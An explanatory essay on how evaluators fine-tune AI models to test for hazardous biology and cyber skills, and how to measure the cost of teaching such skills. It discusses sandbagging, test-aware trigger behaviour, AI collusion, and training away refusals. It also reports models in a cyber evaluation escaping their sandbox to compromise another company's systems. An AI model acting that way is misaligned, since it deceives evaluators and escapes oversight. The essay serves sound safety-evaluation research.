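# How cheaply an AI model can be taught a hazardous skill, as a measure of risk

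## What happens when evaluators fine-tune a model to test for dangerous skills?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Evaluators often fine-tune the model first, training it further on material close to the dangerous task, and then test this version instead of the one the public will get. This makes the results hard to interpret. If the score rises, the training may have uncovered a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

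### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

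Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations: prompts $x$ paired with good answers $y$. The algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. The loss falls as the demonstrated answers become more likely, so the model comes to imitate them. Somebody has to produce those answers, of course.

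Reinforcement learning works from rewards instead. The model generates its own attempts, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. Trainers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so that what they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

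Here $R$ is the reward, $p_0$ is the starting model's probability distribution over answers, $q$ is the new distribution, KL measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With reinforcement learning, the trainer doesn't have to write answers, but training can only strengthen attempts the model makes, so there is nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer.

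Both methods also have a variant that needs less computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes $W + AB$, where $A$ is $d$ by $r$, $B$ is $r$ by $k$, and $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the add-on has 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, which makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor, according to the background section of *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). Using LoRA reduces quality surprisingly little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of the method, cites experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning under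 reinforcement learning.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters by training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. The model then scored 91% on grade-school maths problems. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a results table. Either way, 26 bytes is far too little to store the knowledge needed to solve these problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the frozen weights before training.

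### From a proxy task to a decision

Nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people build a weapon by letting them try. Evaluators therefore work with a substitute. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the process into four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric, meaning the harmful outcome to estimate.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
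3. Get the best performance out of the model on the proxy.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to the original risk.

One example is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. The work concerned severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company sets its capability thresholds below that level of harm. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage otherwise.

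That last condition is about uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model over what they could do without it. An uplift study measures this directly by having some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used proxies instead. They tested biology with four sets of questions on skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and explaining unexpected experimental results. They tested cybersecurity with hacking puzzles and simulated networks.

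OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on the outcome. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches High must have safeguards, a requirement that is hard to meet for a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields, even after fine-tuning, and the company released it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

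The extrapolation in the fourth step is much safer from a low score than from a high one. Wallace and colleagues point out that in their cybersecurity tests, a poor score is strong evidence that a model lacks skills an attack would require, but a good score does not guarantee that it has reached High. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators made a serious attempt to raise it.

### Why a low score can mislead

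The most obvious problem is refusals. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines to answer scores zero regardless of its ability. On one of the four biology tests, a set of free-response questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored 0 because of its refusals. After OpenAI's additional training, it scored above the human experts.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built its testing guidelines (METR, 2024) around this sort of case. The guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which a little training or a better prompt would fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious remedy. Spurious failures include refusing on ethical grounds, giving up halfway and getting the answer format wrong. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure before they record a score.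 It said it had not confirmed these categories by experiment and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, whether by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Prompting is the easiest method, but it misses some skills. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding skills. They trained models that were good at tasks such as coding and maths to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models without using the password.

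On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning often also worked. Fine-tuning did less well when the demonstrations were frequently wrong, so it is not guaranteed to reveal everything a model can do. Still, an evaluator who had tried only ordinary prompts would have badly underestimated these models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists better elicitation methods as an open problem and describes the whole science of such evaluations as nascent.

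Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes that fine-tuning can serve in these tests. It can simulate a human attacker who would modify the model or work hard at prompting it. It can also address the risk that the model itself might underperform during a test and then do better once it is in use. The same training run can serve both purposes, but the risk from attackers depends on who can retrain the model.

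### Who can retrain a model

Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Wallace and colleagues note that versions of many open models with the refusals trained out are already publicly available.

A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. This prevents most retraining, but not all. A thief who copied the weights could do everything that someone with an open-weight model can do, and METR also counts the developer's own employees among those who could retrain the model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version without ever holding the weights.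 The company can inspect the uploaded data and refuse the job, which it can't do when someone retrains a downloaded copy.

METR recommends some fine-tuning even when nobody outside the developer can retrain the model, because it is hard to put a ceiling on what a large population of users might achieve with clever prompts and tools. The case is simpler for open-weight models, since outsiders can retrain them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

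OpenAI calls its version of this test malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains its own model to stop refusing requests or to become more skilled at hazardous tasks, before an attacker can. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it also trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles. Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of refusals, which had hidden some of the model's existing skill, and partly to increased ability in biology.

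### Ten per cent before, sixty per cent after

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on protocol troubleshooting. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong, and the model has to identify the fault. The company has decided in advance to add safeguards if the model scores at least 50%. The model scores 10% at first, then 60% after evaluators fine-tune it on 2,000 worked examples, none of which appear in the test.

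One reading is that the skill was latent, meaning the model already had it before fine-tuning but did not show it by default. Pretraining had included plenty of biology papers and discussions of failed experiments. Something fairly shallow kept the score down, perhaps a habit of listing every possible fault instead of committing to one. On this reading, the 2,000 examples changed the habit and taught the model little new biology.

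The model may instead have lacked the skill until further training taught it. Perhaps the developer had removed this kind of material from the pretraining data. In that case, the model learned the common faults and the reasoning that exposes them from the training examples, well enough to answer questions it had not seen.

Evaluators can't tell from the scores before and after fine-tuning whether training brought out a latent skill or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent skill and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve with more data. (They use "elicit" only for bringing out latent skill, a narrower sense than evaluators generally give it.) Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability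 Creation in Post-Training* that the training method doesn't settle the question either, because a gain after demonstrations or after reinforcement learning could have either cause.

Their mathematics helps to show why. Under the penalised form of reinforcement learning given earlier, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Li and Liu write supervised fine-tuning in the same form, with the demonstrations in place of the reward. Suppose the invented model had a 10% chance of answering each question correctly before training, or odds of 1 to 9. To reach a score of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, training only had to multiply the odds by 13.5, a modest shift among answers the model was already producing.

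But a model that always solved one question in ten and had practically no chance on the rest would also have scored 10%. Multiplying its odds on the remaining questions by 13.5 would still leave them near zero. To reach 60%, it would have to start giving correct answers that it previously had almost no chance of finding.

Evaluators could look for the difference by asking the original model each question fifty times. If it had a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would have a more than 99% chance of getting a given question right at least once. The results would be useful evidence but not conclusive, because some right answers will be lucky guesses. Repeated failure would not prove that the skill is absent either, since Greenblatt and colleagues' models kept performing like a weaker model until someone supplied the password or retrained them. The truth could also be a mixture, as it seems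 to have been for gpt-oss.

Whether fine-tuning brought out a latent skill or taught a new one appears to matter a good deal for risk. Donoway and colleagues reason that people with limited resources might bring out a latent skill with very little data and computing power, whereas a skill that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. But 2,000 examples is not many, and some would say that nobody needs to tell the two cases apart if an attacker could get the same examples and run the same training.

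## Why might it not matter whether a skill was already there?

An attacker who trained the model on the same 2,000 examples would end up with the same 60% score, whether the training had uncovered a skill or taught one. The argument for ignoring a skill's origin starts from this observation. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The risk of misuse depends on what attackers can do with a model.
2. Some attackers can retrain the model.
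3. Teaching the model this particular skill costs no more than those attackers can afford.
4. So the skill counts towards the risk, whatever its origin.

METR comes close to saying this in its elicitation guidelines, which advise evaluators to aim for a score that reflects the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". It applies similar logic when it classifies failures. If a model fails because it lacks today's date, METR counts the failure as spurious, since one line in the prompt would fix it. If a model fails because it lacks knowledge of a whole technical field, METR counts the failure as real, since there is no such easy fix. But METR still partly considers whether the skill was already there, because it also describes spurious failures as unrelated to the model's underlying ability.

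Wallace and colleagues rely on this argument without stating it. They criticise earlier tests of open-weight models for covering only the released version, because determined attackers may fine-tune it. They then compare the final scores of the fine-tuned gpt-oss with those of other models, without trying to separate the skills gpt-oss already had from the ones they taught it.

Greenblatt and colleagues instead say that a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they don't count a prompt as reasonable if it supplies the skill itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. They say that this definition covers the skills that ordinary users or a misaligned model could exploit. It leaves out skills that people with the model's weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning and then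 exploit.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is close to true by definition, as long as the subject is misuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as tests of what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. But the premise needs a comparison with what the attacker could accomplish without the new model. If a freely available model already offers the same help, the new one adds little risk. The risk it adds is called marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this more for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little once the weights were public.

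Whether the second premise is true depends on what the developer is deciding. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems allows separate thresholds for holding a model's weights, using the model internally and deploying it. A developer deciding whether to open-source a model has to consider how others might fine-tune it, which is less of a concern if the model is offered only through a website. The same model, with the same scores, could therefore be safe enough to deploy on a website but too dangerous to open-source.

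Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. Without a limit on the attacker's budget, almost every model would count as dangerous, since training on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise nearly any model's score on a virology test. The budget also has a natural upper limit, because an attacker who could build a comparable model from scratch would gain little from having this one. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars.

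When the budget is fixed, this argument can count in a model's favor as well as against it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors to make it better at finding faults, but it still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. This is decent evidence that an attacker with a similar budget and no better methods would also have failed to bring it up to expert level.

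It is less clear that this was the right attacker to assume. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They treat their results as helping to estimate an upper bound on the danger from novices. Assuming a more skilled attacker is cautious when a model stays below the threshold, but if gpt-oss had crossed it, someone could have objected that no novice would have managed the training.

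But a novice might not need to do the training. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release of gpt-oss. One of its high-urgency recommendations was to clarify what OpenAI assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of attackers with few resources. OpenAI did so in the published paper. METR then pointed out that the stated assumptions did not cover a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and releases the new weights for others to use. METR was not asked to judge whether gpt-oss would pose risks in such a case.

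The start-up example shows that the third premise is too narrow as written, because the person who pays for the training and the person who misuses the model can be different people. A better version would be that the attackers, *or anyone whose retrained model they could get*, can afford the training. How much this matters depends on how often well-funded groups publish such models, and on whether they train them in hazardous fields at all. They wouldn't need bad intentions, since Wallace and colleagues note that hazardous skill could be a by-product of training for ordinary science or cybersecurity.

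### What people could make of a model, and what it might do unprompted

The argument is about human attackers, but evaluators also fine-tune models to find out what they might do without an attacker. Redwood Research uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for estimating an upper limit on the danger from attackers, and *generalization-bounding elicitation* for estimating a limit on the danger from the model itself. The second kind allows for the chance that something the model encounters in use "unlocks" behaviour it didn't show in the test.

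In human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to represent lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably each more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists most likely can't either. To judge such a test, you compare the labour and skill of the two groups. It doesn't matter in this kind of test whether the model already had the skill or was taught it, because the terrorists could use a taught skill just as well as a latent one.

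The argument fails for generalization-bounding elicitation. Suppose a company wants to use its own model for programming but worries that the model might behave well in safety tests and then misbehave once it sees a date showing that the tests are over. Evaluators could train the model to do exactly this and measure how well it performs. A high score would show only that the rule is easy to learn. Redwood Research expects that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could learn to make harmful behaviour depend on whether "2024" appears in the prompt. The second and third premises concern an attacker, but nobody is going to teach this rule to the company's model, so the evaluators need to know what the model could do before they trained it.

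Training a model on tasks that differ from the test is meant to stop it from underperforming without teaching it the tested skill, but it may leave that skill hidden. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, collusion with other AI systems. It may be incapable of collusion, or it may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) on that task alone. Training on tasks too similar to collusion may teach the model the skill. That isn't an error if the test is meant to measure what human attackers could do with the model, provided that they could afford the same training.

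A recent incident shows why developers need the second kind of test. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment and compromise systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. To anticipate an event like this, a developer needs to know what its models can do without further training, not how much it would cost a stranger to teach them to break into a network.

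Models that keep learning while in use may be an exception. Redwood Research discusses a hypothetical model that updates an internal state as it works and learns over periods as long as a month. Such a model might pick up a dangerous skill without an attacker teaching it, and how easily it learns would then matter for both kinds of risk.

### How long the test stays valid

Human-bounding elicitation works best when the model and its surroundings stay fixed, which Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment. But methods for training and prompting keep improving after the test. The 100 contractors may outmatch every lone-wolf terrorist this year, but no developer can assemble a team to match the whole machine-learning research community over the next five years.

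If the weights are secure on the developer's servers, the developer can solve this by repeating the test as methods improve. The contractors will then have access to the same published research as the terrorists, and the developer can add safeguards if the score has risen. With an open-weight model, the developer can repeat the test but can't take the model back. The cost in the third premise therefore has to be the lowest that attackers are likely to face while the model is still useful to them, which may be well below the cost on the day of release.

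Evaluators can only guess at this future cost. In a report on the effects of further training and better tools, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for increases in dangerous capability after the test, which could come from the developer's own later work or from "malicious or reckless external actors". In METR's protocol, evaluators correspondingly adjust the measured score for a given number of further months of effort. This kind of margin counts every extra point equally, whether it comes from a latent skill or a taught one.

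### When nobody outside can retrain the model

For a closed-weight model with no fine-tuning service, the second premise is false for almost everyone, because users can only write prompts. A clever prompt might bring out a latent skill, but it is much less likely to replace hundreds of millions of tokens of training. It therefore matters again whether the skill was already there, and Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a skill becomes the natural one to use. Evaluators could still fine-tune such a model to estimate what the cleverest prompts would bring out, but the case for doing so gets weaker as the training gets longer, because at some point they are adding skills that no prompt would have brought out.

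Theft of a model's weights could suddenly make the second premise true, and METR recommends a safety margin partly for this reason. A group able to steal weights from a leading AI company probably also has money and technical skill, so after a theft the third premise would likely hold for many skills. Taught skills should therefore count toward a closed model's risk, roughly in proportion to the chance of theft, but less than they would if its weights were already public.

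### The reply that origin predicts cost

Even where outsiders can retrain the model, there is a strong case for finding out where a skill came from. Donoway and colleagues suggest that latent skills may take little effort to bring out, while taught ones present a "higher and more predictable" barrier. If they are right, the third premise depends on whether the skill was already there, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

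Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain why a latent skill might take less training to teach than a new one. For a latent skill, the training data only has to show the model which of its abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already do the arithmetic, one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the trainer wants.

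A skill that the model lacks may consist of many separate pieces. Suppose it has $n$ pieces, each training example covers one of them at random, and the model needs to see every piece at least once. The expected number of examples is then

$$E[T] = n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

which grows slightly faster than $n$ itself. For 1,000 pieces it comes to about 7,500 examples, because the last few missing pieces take a long time to turn up. Real learning is messier, and Donoway and colleagues offer these models only as illustrations. A trainer who chose the examples deliberately could also manage with far fewer than 7,500, though not with fewer than 1,000.

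Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, and that a single example can sometimes unlock much of what a model can do. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap studied. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training a model to show one hidden skill could release others, including some that they had locked with different passwords. An attacker might therefore be able to bring out a latent hazardous skill without any examples of the hazardous task.

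This evidence may be circular. If researchers classify a skill as latent because the model learned it from very little data, then latent skills will take little data to learn by definition. The most useful experiments control what the model learned earlier. In one, Donoway and colleagues first taught models multiplication in a different notation, then trained them on the target task. The earlier training reduced the amount of information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers didn't have to infer what the models had already learned from how much information they needed, so the result supports a causal link between the two.

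The experiments behind that result are still far from a test of teaching a hazardous skill to a leading model. Donoway and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and they analyzed only supervised fine-tuning. They measure the information a model absorbs from its training data, which differs from what an attacker would spend. For example, an attacker might pay more for a hundred short examples that only a virologist could write than for a million that anyone could download.

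The claim that teaching a skill has a *more predictable* cost than eliciting a latent one is at least as important as the claim that it costs more. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have elicited latent skills from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. An evaluator can measure only the cost of the best elicitation method found so far, and somebody may later find a prompt that does the same job for free. The cost of teaching can fall too, but a model that lacks the necessary knowledge still has to get it from somewhere.

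None of this refutes the original argument. If evaluators knew exactly what it would cost every relevant attacker to get a skill from a model, knowing the skill's origin would not help them assess misuse any further. But they never know this, so they can use evidence about origin to help predict the cost.

### Five hundred examples or five hundred million tokens

To illustrate the forecast, suppose a company has two open-weight models, A and B, that both score 20% on a test of protocol troubleshooting, and it treats 50% as the danger threshold. A reaches 50% after fine-tuning on 500 worked examples, while B reaches it only after training on 500 million tokens.

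The attacker is a group of three people with $50,000 and six months. One of them is a biologist who needs an hour to write and check each example. For A, the biologist would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is within the group's six months, so A's skill counts.

If B also needs worked examples, and each is 1,000 tokens long, the group has to produce 500,000 of them, which would take the biologist about 250 years. If ordinary scientific articles of 10,000 tokens each would work instead, the group would need 50,000 of them, which is a lot but not impossible. Whether B is out of reach therefore depends on the kind of text it needs as well as the number of tokens.

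Computing power wouldn't be much of an obstacle in either case. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If B has 100 billion parameters, that makes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{8}) = 3 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about 208 chip-hours between them. At $3 an hour the bill is around $625, and even ten failed attempts would leave most of the $50,000 unspent. For this group, almost everything depends on the data.

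If the data has to be worked examples, A counts as dangerous in this attacker's hands and B doesn't. The company can conclude this without knowing where either skill came from. A's skill was probably latent and B's probably wasn't, but A would be just as dangerous if the 500 examples had taught it something new.

Now suppose the company had no time to train either model and knew only that both scored 20%. It would have no reason to treat them differently. If it also knew that B's developers had removed most material on laboratory methods from the pretraining data, while A's had kept it, it would have good reason to expect A to need less training to reach 50%.

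The forecast would also help after the training. Suppose the biologist had time to write only 200 examples. By the measured figures, that would be too few to teach either model the skill. The company could be fairly comfortable about B, which would still need hundreds of thousands more. It should be much less comfortable about A if there were signs that the skill was latent, because the company's evaluators happened to use 500 examples, and 20 better-chosen ones might have been enough.

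## How can the cost of teaching a skill be measured?

Model A in the last example reached the danger threshold after fine-tuning on 500 worked examples. That number depends on more than the model. A harder test or a higher threshold would have raised it, and a better training method or more carefully chosen examples would have lowered it. The number is meaningful only if evaluators specify the test, the threshold, the training method and how the examples are chosen.

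### A definition of teachability

Teachability is how little data, compute and expertise it takes to bring a given model to a stated level on a given task. To turn this into a number, take a model with weights $\theta_0$, a test that gives it a score $S$, and a threshold $\tau$. Then choose a training method $m$ and a limit $c$ on computing power. The number we want is the size of the smallest dataset $D$ that gets the model to the threshold:

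$$n^* = \min\left\{\,|D| \;:\; S(\theta_{m,D}) \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ C(m,D) \le c\,\right\}.$$

Here $\theta_{m,D}$ is the weights after training on $D$ with method $m$, $C(m,D)$ is the computing power this training uses, and $|D|$ is the number of examples in $D$. A smaller $n^*$ means the skill is easier to teach. The test must be held out, meaning that none of its questions appear in $D$, because otherwise the best dataset would be the test's own questions and answers.

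The formula has no term for expertise, so evaluators have to account for it through their choice of $m$ and limits on what $D$ may contain. An evaluator worried about novices might allow only standard software and text that a novice could find, while one worried about a state laboratory would allow much more.

Nobody can compute $n^*$ exactly, because there are far too many possible datasets to try. Evaluators can instead train the model on random samples of increasing size, say 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, and see where the score crosses the threshold. This estimates how many examples someone would need if they didn't choose them carefully, which will usually be more than $n^*$. Because training results vary by chance, evaluators should repeat each run and report how often the model reached the threshold.

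### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a model reaches the threshold with 500 examples, $n^*$ is at most 500, and no later experiment can overturn this as long as the test was sound. If the model fails with 400 examples, $n^*$ may still be 400 or lower, because somebody else might succeed with 100 by using different examples or a different training run.

A successful attempt to teach a model a skill puts an upper limit on the cost, but a failed attempt doesn't put a lower limit on it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* therefore reports its results as "upper bounds on the minimal number of parameters" that a trainer has to adjust.

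In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text about hazardous biology, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. They describe their attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case, since other attacks would probably work better. The budget they used to reach a given level of harm is therefore an upper bound on the budget needed.

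A single success is enough to show that a skill is cheap to teach, but a developer who wants to show that it's expensive can only point to failed attempts. Those failures can still be decent evidence if many capable people have tried many different methods.

Testers also need to have tried methods other than training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning quite well, but they could answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Combining fine-tuning with such a passage defeated every defence in the study.

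### Examples, tokens, steps and hours

The formula counts examples, but many other units are possible. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) mention tokens, training steps, compute and effort. They consider this variety of measures one of the problems that existing testing toolkits don't fully solve. A training step is one update of the weights, usually based on a batch of several examples.

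How large a fine-tuning run appears depends on the unit used to measure it. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs took 10,000 steps and used 80,000 distinct examples, which came from only 24,453 documents. The model processed 305 million tokens in two passes through the data, so an attacker would have to collect only about 150 million. Training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

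The choice of unit can also change which model ranks as easier to teach. Suppose two models, C and D, reach the same threshold on the same test. C has 100 billion parameters and learns from 300 long worked solutions, each of which takes an expert two hours to write. D has 7 billion parameters and learns from 5,000 short questions and answers, which take three minutes each. C needs fewer examples, but its examples take 600 hours to write, compared with 250 hours for D's.

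| Unit | Model C | Model D | Cheaper to teach |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|
| Examples | 300 | 5,000 | C |
| Training steps (10 examples per step for C, 50 for D) | 30 | 100 | C |
| Tokens (4,000 per example for C, 100 for D) | 1.2 million | 500,000 | D |
| Arithmetic operations | $7.2 \times 10^{17}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ | D |
| Expert hours | 600 | 250 | D |
| Expert fees at $100 an hour | $60,000 | $25,000 | D |

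For a small group with one biologist, expert hours matter most, so D is the more worrying model even though it needs almost 17 times as many examples. If somebody had already published the 5,000 questions and answers, D would need almost no expert time, but the first four rows of the table would stay the same.

Which of two real studies made the larger training attempt can also depend on whether you count steps or examples. In a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps on at most 1,000 distinct examples, while Tamirisa and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps on as many as 54,258 examples.

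Steps are probably the least useful of these units for judging what an attacker can afford. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get. They used a dataset that was a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material, and its creators had reported spending over $200,000 on a project that included it. That sum also paid for the test questions, so it overstates the price of the training text. Casper and colleagues, in a paper with the same two lead authors, call it unclear how much of an obstacle data would be.

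The number of trained parameters is an even worse guide to an attacker's costs, since someone with suitable hardware can often train more of them for little extra money. *Quantifying Elicitation* fits a curve showing how much of the performance gap training closes as that number rises. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closes 95% of the gap. Evaluators could usefully draw the same kind of curve for examples or expert hours, so that readers could look up how many are needed to reach their chosen threshold.

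### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues propose a unit called excess description length (EDL), which depends less on how long the examples are or how someone divides them up. EDL estimates, in bits, how much information a model has absorbed from its training data that also helps it predict new data.

It uses the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, its loss on that answer is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. At a probability of 1/2 the loss is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. (Training software usually reports loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.)

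To calculate EDL, go through the training examples once and record the model's loss on each one just before the model learns from it. When training is over, measure the average loss on held-out examples. Then subtract this final loss from each recorded loss and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right].$$

Suppose there are four training examples, the recorded losses are 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. Then

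$$\mathrm{EDL} = 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 5.0 \text{ bits}.$$

Donoway and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer to which the model gives a high probability takes few bits to send. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way.

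In the example, sending the four answers takes $3.0 + 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 7.0$ bits. Bob then has the same trained model as Alice, but sending four new answers would still take 0.5 bits each, or 2.0 bits in total. The difference of 5.0 bits measures how much the model has learned that carries over to new questions.

Evaluators should record each loss before the update, because afterwards the model may have memorised the answer, which doesn't help with new questions. If the answers to four-option questions were assigned at random, a model that guessed evenly would have a loss of 2 bits on each example in both training and the test, so its EDL would be zero however long the training went on. Evaluators can use random answers to check that their measurement works.

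Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to help distinguish latent skills from taught ones, based on how EDL changes as the dataset grows. To estimate how much teaching a skill takes, you can ignore that distinction and use the total number of bits the model had absorbed when it reached the threshold. A lower total means the model needed less information to reach it.

The total EDL is only useful for comparing models that reached the same level of skill. A model that learned nothing would also have an EDL of zero, but that wouldn't mean the skill was easy to teach.

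EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose a slower method gives losses of 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9 bits on the same four examples, and further passes through the data then bring the final test loss down to the same 0.5 bits. The EDL is now 7.7 bits instead of 5.0, even though the data and the final test loss are the same.

The choice of test matters too, because the final loss is an average over the test questions. If training teaches a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of the questions, it lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. Learning a small hazardous skill could therefore have almost no effect on the loss on a broad biology test, so the test should consist of the hazardous task itself.

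### What a bit costs

EDL leaves out what the attacker paid for the data. For example, two datasets might each supply 2,000 bits and have the same EDL. The first could be compiled from public websites in a few days for $500. The second could contain the results of 400 experiments, each supplying 5 bits and costing $1,000, for a total of $400,000, or 800 times as much as the first.

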